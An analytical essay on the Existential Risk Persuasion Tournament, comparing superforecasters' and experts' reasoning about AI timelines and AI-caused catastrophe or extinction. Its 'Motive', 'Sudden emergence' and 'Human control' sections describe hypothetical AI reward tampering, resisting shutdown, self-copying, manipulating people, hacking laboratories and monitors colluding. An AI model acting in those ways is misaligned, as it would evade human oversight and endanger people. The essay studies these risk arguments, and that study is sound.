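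A difference in available information could also explain both results more simply, without any difference in reasoning ability. Earlier surveys had published experts' estimates of existential risk, and Karger said in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris that the XPT experts' forecasts were roughly in line with them. Nobody had published comparable forecasts from superforecasters. Participants who read the surveys could therefore make a decent guess about the experts' forecasts, but superforecasters would have had an advantage in predicting other superforecasters.

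Real outcomes are a better test, and they don't justify giving superforecasters extra weight as a group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute also found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than experts had. Within each group, high scorers might still be more accurate than low scorers. To find out whether any such difference reflects more than familiarity with their own group, the organisers could score each participant separately on predicting the other group's forecasts, and compare that score with the participant's accuracy on resolved questions.

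### What the most worried participants got wrong

In the 2025 journal version of the study, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. These overestimates would have lowered their reciprocal scores, which helps explain why participants with high reciprocal scores tended to give low risk estimates.

People often assume that others think more like them than they really do, and on questions like these that mistake can hurt worried people's scores more. Suppose one participant gives extinction caused by AI a 20% chance and another gives it 0.01%. Both try to predict the median forecast of each group, which was 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, and both give answers a quarter of the way from the true median to their own view. The worried participant predicts 5.3% for superforecasters and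 7.3% for experts, and is wrong by more than four percentage points both times. The unworried participant predicts 0.29% and 2.3%, and is wrong by less than one point both times. The unworried participant gets a much better score despite making the same mistake, because a prediction can't be far below a median that is already close to zero.

This example assumes that people's predictions shift in percentage points. If they shift by ratios instead, the worried participant can score higher. So the example shows that the link between high scores and low risk estimates could appear even if both sides understood each other equally badly, but it doesn't prove that the link is an artefact.

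Overestimating agreement also doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong about AI. Their reasons concerned what AI systems might be able to do and whether people could control them, and a mistake about superforecasters' opinions has no bearing on either. A scientist with a correct but unpopular theory might overestimate how many colleagues accept it, particularly if she thinks the evidence is obvious. Some participants may also have guessed too high because most of the people they talked to about AI were worried too. This would be the reverse of the superforecasters' familiarity advantage, since knowing a small community well helps only when predicting that community's answers.

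The finding is more damaging if the worried participants treated agreement as evidence. Someone who settled on 10% partly because they thought most well-informed people would say something similar should lower that estimate on learning that the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The finding also suggests that some of them didn't understand why others were unconvinced, which would have made it harder to write a rationale that answered those doubts. Karger and colleagues go further, saying the overestimates are consistent with people looking for evidence that confirmed their views. They add that the same participants made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near term. That pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be safe for some years and very dangerous later.

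## What reasons did forecasters give about when advanced AI would arrive?

Any forecast of AI risk depends partly on when, if ever, people build systems far more capable than those of 2022. One XPT team wrote that AI probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe until there was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. The organisers asked about timing in two main ways.

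The first question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Relying on one person's judgment avoids some arguments about definitions, but it requires forecasters to predict that judgment as well as progress in AI. Team 343 listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles.

The second was when somebody would train a single "advanced AI" system with four abilities. It would have to pass for human during two hours of questioning by judges trying to expose it, answer questions well across many expert fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

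Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median forecasts:

| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Date of advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

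Both groups thought AGI more likely than not this century. They disagreed mostly about whether it would come before 2050, which the experts thought more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, but only five AI experts forecast Bostrom's verdict and nine forecast the date of advanced AI, so every figure in the last column is weak evidence. During the tournament, the spread of the AI experts' dates for advanced AI grew by 35%, while the spread of the superforecasters' dates shrank by 38%.

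The forecasts varied a lot with the wording of the question. In the postmortem survey, the organisers defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound change. The median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13% among superforecasters, 25% among all experts and 20% among AI experts. Superforecasters had given a higher probability that Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2050. This may be because they expected him to do so long before AGI could replace workers, or because many more people answered the survey than the Bostrom question. Neither explanation accounts for why 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, when only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070, just two years earlier.

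### The case for later arrival

Hadshar quotes summaries from nine teams, numbered 336 to 344, and these too leave out which group each argument came from.

Seven of the nine teams recorded doubts that developers could reach AGI by scaling, which means training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power ("compute"). Team 337 reported the view that "Something better than deep learning will be needed." Team 340 expected AGI to take "at least one and probably a few paradigm-shifts" and thought it extremely hard to predict when a scientific breakthrough would come. This argument depends on deep learning lacking something that more compute can't supply. But teams 341 and 342 supported it largely by appealing to authority, saying that many experts believed current methods had fundamental limits.

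Team 343 raised a similar doubt using a base rate, noting that earlier approaches to machine learning had also improved quickly until they reached their limits. Progress of that kind follows an S-shaped curve, and someone on the steep part can't tell where it will flatten. This is a reason to distrust simple extrapolation, but it doesn't support any particular date for AGI, because the curve could flatten after AGI as easily as before it.

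Other forecasters thought that combining abilities would be much harder than achieving them one at a time. Suppose each of the four abilities in the advanced AI question had an 80% chance of existing by some date. If the four were independent, the chance of having them all would be only 41%. The same advances help with several of them, so the actual chance would be higher than that, but still below 80%. Team 343 cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who had argued that even the best systems were still highly specialised. Team 336 countered with Gato, a DeepMind system from 2022 that performed many different kinds of task with one network. Team 336 also noted that probably nobody was trying to build a system with exactly these four abilities, and that developers might never bother to test a superior system on *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is a reason to forecast a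 later date for the organisers' question, but it has little to do with how capable AI will be.

Some teams thought a shortage of training data could also slow progress. Team 341 wrote that "most human behavior is not yet digitized", so for most problems there would be nothing to train on. The most specific evidence came from DeepMind's work on its language model Chinchilla, which had shown that researchers were making models too large for the amount of text they used. Team 336 inferred that there would not be enough text to train models with more than about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. It did not expect GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, to be much larger than Chinchilla. Team 340 agreed that progress in text systems might be stalling but wasn't sure this would last, because developers could turn to video.

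The clearest base-rate argument was that past predictions about AI had been too optimistic. Forecasters on team 341 who took the long view noted that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for around 75 years. Team 337 called past technology predictions in general "excessively optimistic", and cited a Wikipedia list of old AI predictions and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. For this reason, team 337 thought it worth considering forecasts of close to 0% for Bostrom affirming AGI by 2030, 15–40% by 2050 and around 70% by 2100. This was one of the few published reasons that came with numbers, and the superforecasters' medians were consistent with them.

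Several teams also doubted that spending on AI could keep growing. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a companion post by Hadshar, includes their arguments. Team 341 used a calculation by the research group AI Impacts, which had extended the 2018 growth rate and found that a single training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' entire budgets. OpenAI had put the doubling time in 2018 at 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Growth that fast had to end, but the calculation doesn't show how much it would slow. A later analysis with more data found a doubling every six months, which would still quadruple the cost every year.

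To argue that spending had already slowed, the teams cited recent trends. Team 337 thought the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, and team 341 noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Team 336 saw Meta and Google cutting costs and wrote that the days of "easy money" might be over. Some members of team 340 suspected that researchers had spent so much partly to show off and that companies would soon spend more sensibly.

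Finally, forecasters said that events outside AI could delay advanced AI, including war, recession, regulation, attacks on AI systems and catastrophes with other causes. Team 339 observed that a war could halt progress or start an arms race that sped it up. Some members of team 338 put more than a 5% chance on human extinction at distant dates, and so gave "never" as their high-end date for advanced AI. Team 344, however, saw a catastrophe as the only likely obstacle, and used this to support very high forecasts of a 55% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2030 and a 100% chance by 2050. Team 336 borrowed an idea from Bostrom to suggest that humanity might live in a simulation whose operators would prevent AGI.

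### The case for earlier arrival

Most arguments for earlier dates started from AI progress over the previous few years. Team 341 listed advances in vision, speech, language, planning, robotics and image generation, and called the latest text and image models "more impressive than most had imagined at this stage". Participants had seen GPT-3 and, during 2022, the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Some members of team 341 extrapolated from the improvement between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and from rumours about GPT-4, and concluded that a system might pass the two-hour Turing test within a decade.

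Growth in compute could explain this trend. Team 343 described the scaling hypothesis, which holds that "no further theoretical breakthroughs are needed to build AGI", and said it had recently become more popular. If the hypothesis is true, the date of AGI depends mainly on how soon somebody can afford a large enough training run. Some forecasters on team 337 compared the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 with the previous 78 years of computing, and argued that even a fraction of the earlier improvement would make computers vastly more powerful within a couple of decades. Others hoped quantum computing would help, though the evidence for this was much weaker. Team 341 quoted a prediction that it could "supercharge" AI, following a Chinese laboratory demonstration in 2020.

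A related argument was that language models gained abilities nobody had programmed in. Team 341 noted that the models learned how people use words in context and could then write poems and fiction, and that they learned more as developers gave them more resources and parameters. This is a reply to the worry that AGI must wait until researchers understand the human mind, since developers hadn't needed a theory of poetry to get a system that wrote poems, and perhaps wouldn't need one of general intelligence. Team 336 found the case for scaling strong enough to warn that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". It expected some bottlenecks that compute and data could not overcome, but pointed out that developers might reach AGI without removing all of them.

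Forecasters who expected advanced AI sooner also cited the record of past predictions. Team 343 wrote that machine-learning researchers had been reaching milestones faster than experts expected, often achieving within a decade or two what had seemed impossible, though it conceded that success in one domain is different from AGI. The two camps reached opposite conclusions because the later camp used 75 years of predictions, mostly about human-level intelligence, while the earlier camp used a few recent years of predictions, mostly about narrow tasks. Team 341 said its members differed mainly over whether to rely on recent trends or the long view.

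Team 341 also cited forecasts that had moved earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI had come forward by 15 years within months, to 2042. The team added that AI researchers in a survey now expected human-level machine intelligence in 37 years, down from 45 years in 2016. Because six years had passed since 2016, the researchers' expected date had moved only from 2061 to 2059.

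Team 341 also cited these forecasts as expert opinion, arguing that people who had studied the question at length deserved some deference. It named Kurzweil, the Metaculus community and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who had recently moved her median from 2050 to 2040. It also cited Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who estimated about 50% by 2060 and 67% by 2100. His estimates gave little support for an early date, since they were close to the superforecasters' own. Kurzweil and Metaculus were disputed authorities, as team 337 used both as examples of excessive optimism.

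### Cotra's biological anchors

Some of these reasons can be traced into numbers through formal models of when AI will arrive. Cotra published the best known in 2020. She estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In simplified form, they can afford it in the first year t when

S(t) × H(t) ≥ R(t),

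where S is the money someone will spend on the largest training run, H is the number of calculations a dollar buys, and R is the number of calculations the training requires. R falls as algorithms improve. Cotra estimated its 2020 value from biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime or the computation done over the whole of evolution. Those comparisons differ enormously, so she used a probability distribution for R, and the model's output is a probability for each year.

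The organisers did not ask about R, but they asked about quantities close to the other inputs to Cotra's model. Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into the model and left Cotra's distribution for R unchanged.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
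| Years for spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

Team 338 explained that the lower spending forecasts started from "present project costs with a modest multiplier", while the higher ones followed Cotra in estimating how much a company could eventually afford. Cotra assumed AI companies would have a strong incentive to build a transformative system, looked at their cash and borrowing power, and put spending on a single training run at $100 billion in 2040. For the longer term, she capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, after comparing it with the Manhattan and Apollo projects. The superforecasters' doubling time implies that the largest run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million.

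If rates stayed constant, the largest training run would grow about a millionfold over 25 years on Cotra's figures for price and spending, ignoring her cap, and about 540-fold on the superforecasters' figures. The superforecasters also started from a much smaller run.

The forecasts on hardware differed partly because the organisers asked for the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Team 337 also reported that five of its eight forecasters had mistakenly used outdated prices. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but they were forecasting progress on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and she expected slower progress on anything as broad as transformative AI. Hadshar adjusted for this by lengthening their halving time to 2.7 years, and the results barely changed.

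Replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the chance that developers can afford the necessary compute from 46% to about 20% by 2050, and from 78% to about 60% by 2100. Spending growth accounts for more of the difference than any other input. Hadshar also tried the forecasts of experts from all fields, which were generally closer to Cotra's but produced probabilities similar to the superforecasters'. The two groups' results differed substantially only with their most aggressive inputs, which gave a 51% chance by 2050 for the experts and 32% for the superforecasters.

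### Epoch's Direct Approach

Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, released a similar model in May 2023. It replaces the biological comparisons with scaling laws, which describe how a network's errors fall as developers add compute. A third post, *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023), compares Epoch's default inputs with both groups' forecasts.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | Epoch defaults |
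|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.21–0.65 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35M (2024) | $60M (2024) | $60M (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91.4% |
| Resulting median date of transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |
| Resulting chance by 2070 | 53% | 65% | 76% |

The participants' ranges run from the group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th, while Epoch's are 80% intervals, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Epoch's figures also rely on studies published after the tournament closed, including an estimate of what GPT-4 cost to train.

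Forecasters disagreed about whether algorithmic progress would continue at its past rate. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 in seven years. Team 340 extended that rate and got a factor of 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. Hadshar notes that forecasters above the median extrapolated in this way, while those at or below it assumed progress would slow. Team 337 gave the usual reason for expecting a slowdown, which was that such rapid growth tends to revert to the mean. Team 340 added that recent work had favoured bigger models over efficient ones. Team 339 thought stagnation and continued exponential growth were equally plausible, and concluded, "No one seems to know." Even full extrapolation gives only 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, near the bottom of Epoch's range, so part of the gap comes from the choice of historical data.

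The experts put the cost of the largest run at $60 million and the superforecasters put it at $35 million, but this input hardly affects the model's results. Growth in spending matters most, and the two groups' ranges for it overlapped. The low end of the experts' range was below the superforecasters'. At the high end, the superforecasters had spending growing about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2050, and the experts about a hundredfold. Both groups were "slow" on this input, since even at Epoch's lowest rate spending would grow about two thousandfold.

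Opinions within each group also varied more than the medians suggest. In the postmortem survey, 26% of superforecasters thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2070, while 64% of experts thought it was less likely than that, so those superforecasters had shorter timelines than most experts. These comparisons include experts from every field because only five to seven AI experts had answered the relevant questions.

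The Direct Approach also gives a rough idea of which reasons mattered most to the superforecasters. Replacing Epoch's inputs with theirs lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2070 from 76% to 53%. When asked directly, they gave it a 3.75% chance, but the survey required world output to grow by more than 15% in a single year, a much harder test than Epoch's. They gave a 13% chance to AGI by 2070, which is a closer match. Slow growth in spending and slow algorithmic progress therefore can't explain most of their scepticism. Differences in definition may explain some of the 40-point gap between 53% and 13%, but much of it probably reflects most teams' recorded doubt that any affordable amount of compute would produce AGI without new breakthroughs.

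## What reasons did they give about whether AI could kill most or all people?

Forecasters could expect AGI this century without expecting a disaster. The superforecasters' median probability that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2100 was about 75%, but their median probability that AI would cause human extinction by then was 0.38%. They must have based much of their optimism on what they thought AI would do, or fail to do, once it was built.

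The fullest public account of these reasons is a post on AI risk that Hadshar co-wrote and the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023. It draws on the summaries that the nine teams wrote for the questions on catastrophe and extinction caused by AI, sorting their arguments under six headings and quoting the teams by number in footnotes. One heading covers whether advanced AI would arrive in time, and the others cover means, motive, the speed of AI's emergence, misalignment and human control.

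The compilers didn't count how many people held each argument, and they usually left out which group it came from, as did the team summaries. The number of teams that recorded an argument is a rough guide to how often it came up, but not to how much it changed anyone's forecast. The compilers also moved an argument they thought was misfiled. Team 343 had listed a scenario in which AI makes the Earth uninhabitable among the reasons for lower forecasts, and the compilers treated this as a mistake and put it with the reasons for higher forecasts.

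### Means

Forecasters who gave higher probabilities named nuclear weapons, biological weapons, nanotechnology, attacks on supply chains, and technologies that nobody has thought of yet as possible means. Some of these don't require AGI. Team 340 pointed out that narrow AI, which does only one kind of task, could be dangerous if people used it in war or built it into the energy, food or financial systems. Team 337 worried that armed forces adopt new technology before they understand it, and thought this was making an AI-related nuclear war more likely over time.

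Team 343 went through some of the more exotic means and doubted each one. It distinguished intelligence from knowledge, arguing that no AI, however clever, can deduce the results of experiments that nobody has done. It added that a weapon design kills nobody until someone makes the weapon in quantity and uses it. Team 341's partial answer was that a sufficiently capable AI could manipulate people or break into their software to gain control of existing laboratories and factories. That would get around the AI's lack of a body, but the experiments would still take time.

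Others thought people would fight back. Team 336 said that an AI planning to do without humans would first need its own supply of chips, minerals and robots, and that people would probably attack it while it was trying to get them. The team listed six nuclear-armed countries whose forces might join the attack. Team 342 added that AI could strengthen defences as well as weapons, for example by helping to develop medical countermeasures. But the team conceded that defences against small drones lag several years behind the drones, and that vaccines take time to produce at scale, delays that a fast-moving attacker could exploit.

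Team 341 also argued that "ultimately all it takes is one careless actor". Suppose, for illustration, that fifty developers each have a 0.1% chance of building a system that kills a tenth of humanity. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them builds such a system is about 5%. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, because all fifty systems would face the same armies and laws, and the first failed attempt would put everyone on guard. The argument is still a good reason not to judge the risk by the most careful developer.

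### The last 5,000 people

The most common reason for a low extinction forecast was that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard. Team 339 described it as perhaps the most common argument, and seven of the nine teams recorded some version of it. The argument depends heavily on the tournament's definition of extinction as a population below 5,000. An event that killed 99.9999% of 8 billion people would leave 8,000 survivors and wouldn't count as extinction.

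Several teams considered where those survivors might live. Team 344 put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand. The tribes alone are about twice the threshold, and they don't depend on the electricity, trade or medicine that an AI might disrupt. Team 337 added that people are ingenious and have adapted to large changes before.

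The teams also argued that an AI would have little motive to find and kill isolated people, because doing so would take a lot of resources and gain it very little. Team 339 considered two of the standard worrying scenarios. It thought an AI that wanted raw materials wouldn't search every small island for human bodies to use, and an AI that wanted to avoid being switched off wouldn't see a jungle village as a threat. Team 343 compared remote peoples to raccoons, which an AGI would also have no reason to exterminate.

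The argument is strong against one scenario, in which an AI fights humanity and stops when it has won. Some people who were worried about AI also took the argument seriously. In the spring of 2023, the institute ran a follow-up study in which 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, debated 11 people concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked both groups for the best arguments on each side. The sceptics named the difficulty of killing everyone, and five of the concerned participants listed it among the sceptics' best points.

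One reply was that forecasters were judging the difficulty by present technology. Team 338 noted that an AGI could develop technologies "not currently contemplated". This is hard to refute but also hard to use in a forecast, because nobody can say how likely an unimagined technology is or what it would do. It is still a reason to avoid extremely low forecasts, since someone who says one in a million has to be confident about the limits of systems much more capable than any human engineer.

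The better reply was that an AI could kill people without hunting them. Team 338 imagined an AI altering the atmosphere for some industrial purpose, with no concern for living things. Team 343 suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. Such changes would also reach people in the Sahara and uncontacted tribes, even though they posed no threat. The raccoon comparison has the same weakness, because although raccoons do well around humans, humans have wiped out many other species without any hostility toward them. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the concerned group began its reasoning with such extinctions, especially those of the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after people arrived.

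However, the side-effect scenarios require much more than a successful attack. An AI would need enough industry to change the whole planet, and would have to keep control of that industry for years while people tried to stop it. The scenarios answer the objection that an AI would have no reason to kill remote peoples, but not the objection that humans would resist.

### Motive

Team 337 thought it unlikely that all AI systems would have "ill intent". If AI systems did get involved in human affairs, the team expected them to control people rather than destroy them, because people could be useful. The team also asked why an AGI would compete for resources on Earth when there are far more in space, where machines might have an advantage over humans. That may be true in the long run, but an AI would have to build its first rockets and factories from resources on Earth.

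The other side replied that an AI could be dangerous without any intent to harm people. An AI expert on team 341 made this argument most carefully. Developers often train AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for doing well. In most plausible cases, the expert argued, an advanced system could get more reward for less effort by tampering with how the reward is given. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or shut it down. The system would foresee this, and could protect its reward only by making sure that nobody could interfere, which would probably be catastrophic for humanity.

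The first step assumes that the system would care about the reward itself. A system trained with rewards might instead care about the things that earned them, just as someone who learned the piano for pocket money may come to care about music. The last step is also doubtful, because an AI might prevent interference by hiding or by copying itself to other computers, without killing a tenth of the world's population. Team 341 thought the danger would continue even after the AI was safe from shutdown, because it would need more and more computing power to store an ever larger reward and would eventually turn all available matter into computers. If so, remote peoples would be no safer than anyone else.

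Team 342 described a case in which no AI has any plans for humans, but several AGI systems fight one another for control of the future and people die in the crossfire.

Participants in the follow-up study had the same debate using the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same things along the way, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Some of the concerned participants thought this likely. Several sceptics answered that nobody had given a convincing reason to expect an AI to decide to eliminate humanity, and one thought AI was just as likely to turn out benevolent as malevolent. That last point doesn't answer the argument, which doesn't depend on malevolence. A stronger objection from the sceptics was that the reasoning was theoretical and no real system had yet behaved this way.

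### Sudden emergence

If AI becomes dangerous gradually, people will probably see smaller accidents first and have time to respond, but they may not if it goes from harmless to overwhelming within months. Several teams thought a sudden jump was plausible because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version then does the same. Team 343 suggested that an AGI could become more capable quickly by finding more efficient algorithms, and so getting more intelligence from the same hardware, or by spreading to the many cloud computers already connected to the internet.

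Team 338 guessed that the process might begin after 5 to 15 more orders of magnitude of computing power, or the equivalent in better algorithms, when AI would contribute enough to AI research to start a feedback loop. That range, from a hundred thousand to a quadrillion times more, is too wide to be a very useful prediction. The superforecasters' figures for prices and spending imply that the largest training run would grow about 540-fold in 25 years, a little under three orders of magnitude. Better algorithms, with Hadshar's adjusted halving time of 2.7 years, would add nearly three more. The total just reaches the bottom of team 338's range, so someone who accepted both the guess and the superforecasters' inputs could expect the loop to start around the middle of the century at the earliest.

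Teams also cited past surprises. Team 343 noted that GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic that nobody had programmed into it and that GPT-2 couldn't do. Team 344 listed four recent systems for language, mathematics, programming and images, and thought most machine-learning researchers ten years earlier would have considered them very unlikely by 2022. These examples show that abilities can appear unexpectedly, but they are weak evidence for a loop of self-improvement, since people designed and trained all of these systems.

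The compilers list no arguments against sudden emergence, though some forecasters probably had them. Sceptics in the follow-up study wrote that technology takes time and repeated attempts to develop and deploy, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly. People who take gradual change for granted may not think to defend it, especially if the organisers don't ask them directly.

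### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Forecasters who expected developers to avoid this mostly relied on future work. Team 339 noted that AI safety had become a popular subject and would probably keep growing. It added that forecasters tend to underestimate defence in very uncertain situations with no base rate, perhaps because a threat is easier to picture than the many dull measures that might prevent it. Team 337 reported hopes for built-in fail-safes, AI systems with only one function each, and AGIs that monitor other AGIs. Such monitoring works only if the AGIs doing it are aligned, or at least don't cooperate with the systems they monitor.

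Other forecasters thought safety research was falling behind. Team 344 cited a tournament run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team called this data point "isolated, but illustrative", which is fair, since one benchmark can't establish a trend. But this is one of the few places where a team supported a claim about safety with a measurement.

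Teams 337 and 341 also reported that companies under pressure to make money might release systems they couldn't govern. Team 337 thought people might dismiss the threat because it sounds strange, or might be too busy with ordinary dangers such as cancer and car accidents to prepare for a collective one. These reasons are about human institutions, so knowing a lot about machine learning doesn't help much in judging them, and superforecasters may have been able to judge them at least as well as AI experts.

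How much misalignment matters depends on how many attempts people get to correct it. Engineers usually make technology safe by fixing it after it fails. Team 336 warned that people might not get many more chances if their first attempt with a sufficiently powerful system went badly. A forecaster who expected slow progress could fully agree with the pessimists about the state of safety research in 2022 and still expect developers to solve the problem in time.

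### Human control

Many forecasters who gave low probabilities assumed that people would never put AI in charge of anything dangerous enough to kill most or all people. Members of team 341 expected that nobody would give it sole authority over nuclear weapons, and team 338 recorded the view that a human would always stay in the loop. One member of team 344 argued that faster decisions would bring no benefit because nuclear warfare involves unavoidable delays, while an AI that misread its sensors could start a war by mistake.

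Team 338 also recorded the opposite view, that armed forces are being pushed towards using AI because they want to decide more quickly how to respond to a suspected nuclear attack, and perhaps because they mistakenly believe AI would be less likely to launch by accident. Both teams thought AI would make this decision badly, but they disagreed about whether generals would realise this. Evidence about what armed forces are buying could help to settle that disagreement.

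Team 339 expected people to hand over non-military responsibilities gradually, for "efficiency and convenience", until AI systems were running things that people needed to survive. This is harder to prevent than a single reckless decision, because each step can be sensible on its own. The argument that nobody would give AI control also doesn't apply to an AI that takes control through the manipulation and hacking that team 341 described.

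Forecasters divided over regulation in much the same way. According to team 337, the optimists thought governments would act if and when AI became a risk, and the pessimists didn't think regulation was possible. A member of team 341 imagined the countries where most researchers want to live banning the training of AI systems to optimise humans. The optimists' position depends on governments having time to act after the danger becomes visible. Team 336 thought governments might not have that time if developers could reach AGI unexpectedly just by making a model four times larger.

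### How the questions shaped the reasons

The argument about remote survivors matters much more for extinction than for catastrophe, which required the deaths of only a tenth of humanity. Team 341 argued that killing 800 million people would also take enormous logistical effort. But most people live within reach of shared supply chains, so an attacker trying to cause a catastrophe could ignore places like the Sahara and the Amazon.

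The table compares the median forecasts for 2100 for AI and other risks. The figures for engineered pathogens come from the postmortem survey.

| Cause | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1 in 4 |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |

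Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. For AI, their probability of extinction was about 1/6 of their probability of catastrophe, while for nuclear weapons it was about 1/54. These ratios are rough, but the difference between them is large. Remote peoples are just as remote in a nuclear war as in an AI catastrophe. If superforecasters had thought logistics protected people equally well against both, the two ratios would have been close. They must have given some weight to the replies to the logistics argument, or to the fact that an AI could keep acting after the first disaster, whereas bombs do no more once people have used them.

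The table also suggests that the most common argument for a low extinction forecast explains little of the gap between the two groups. If superforecasters had used the AI experts' ratio of 1 in 4, their median for extinction would have been 0.53%, and the experts' median would still have been more than five times as high. The follow-up study also suggests that the argument explains little. Its participants forecast whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, so a few surviving villages would not affect the answer. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

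A commenter under the 2023 post asked why the organisers had left out permanent loss of control, and someone replying for the institute guessed that deaths were easier to define. The commenter expected forecasts of loss of control to fall between those for extinction and catastrophe. They could easily have been higher than both, because an AI could take control without killing anyone. The logistics argument would have been almost irrelevant to such forecasts. Team 337 predicted that AI would rather control people than destroy them, which was reassuring on the XPT's questions but would have been a reason for a high forecast of loss of control.

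Adding the question wouldn't necessarily have brought the groups' forecasts for 2100 together. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The groups were much closer when the researchers changed both the outcome and the deadline. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. On an XPT question ending in 2100, a forecaster who expected AI to do terrible harm in 2300 would have given the same answer as one who thought it perfectly safe.

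### Multiplying the steps

Some participants turned reasons like these into a number by listing the steps that would lead to disaster, estimating the probability of each one given the steps before it, and multiplying. The XPT's question documents mentioned a well-known estimate of this kind by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a 65% chance that building advanced AI systems that can plan strategically would be possible and affordable by 2070, an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build them, a 40% chance that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do, and a 65% chance that some of the systems would then seek power with severe effects. The product is about 14%. His estimate for existential catastrophe was 5%, which implies a chance of a little over one in three that all the remaining steps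 would happen if those four did.

The next table applies the method to the arguments in the XPT. The first row uses the two groups' median probabilities that Bostrom will affirm the existence of AGI by 2100. The other probabilities are illustrative, and no participant gave them.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones have happened | Low chain | High chain |
|---|---|---|
| AGI exists by 2100 | 75% | 87% |
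| Some AGI systems are dangerously misaligned | 30% | 50% |
| People hand them enough control, or fail to stop them taking it | 25% | 45% |
| They kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 35% | 60% |
| **Catastrophe** | **2.0%** | **11.7%** |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 15% | 25% |
| **Extinction** | **0.30%** | **2.9%** |

On any single step, the two forecasters' probabilities differ by at most 25 percentage points and at most a factor of 1.8, but their extinction forecasts differ tenfold, roughly as the real groups' did. If the low forecaster adopted the other's 50% for misalignment, their extinction forecast would rise only from 0.30% to 0.49%. Neither forecaster needs to have made an obvious mistake, and resolving any one disagreement would leave most of the gap.

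One participant suspected that long chains of steps push people towards answers of around 5%, because people find it hard to imagine each step properly and so drift towards 50%. This participant thought about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's approach with their own numbers. Four steps at 50% give 6.3%, and five give 3.1%, which is almost exactly the AI experts' median for extinction. If the true probability of each of five steps were 90%, the right answer would be 59%, and if it were 10%, the right answer would be one in 100,000. A forecaster who put each step at 50% would say about 3% in both cases.

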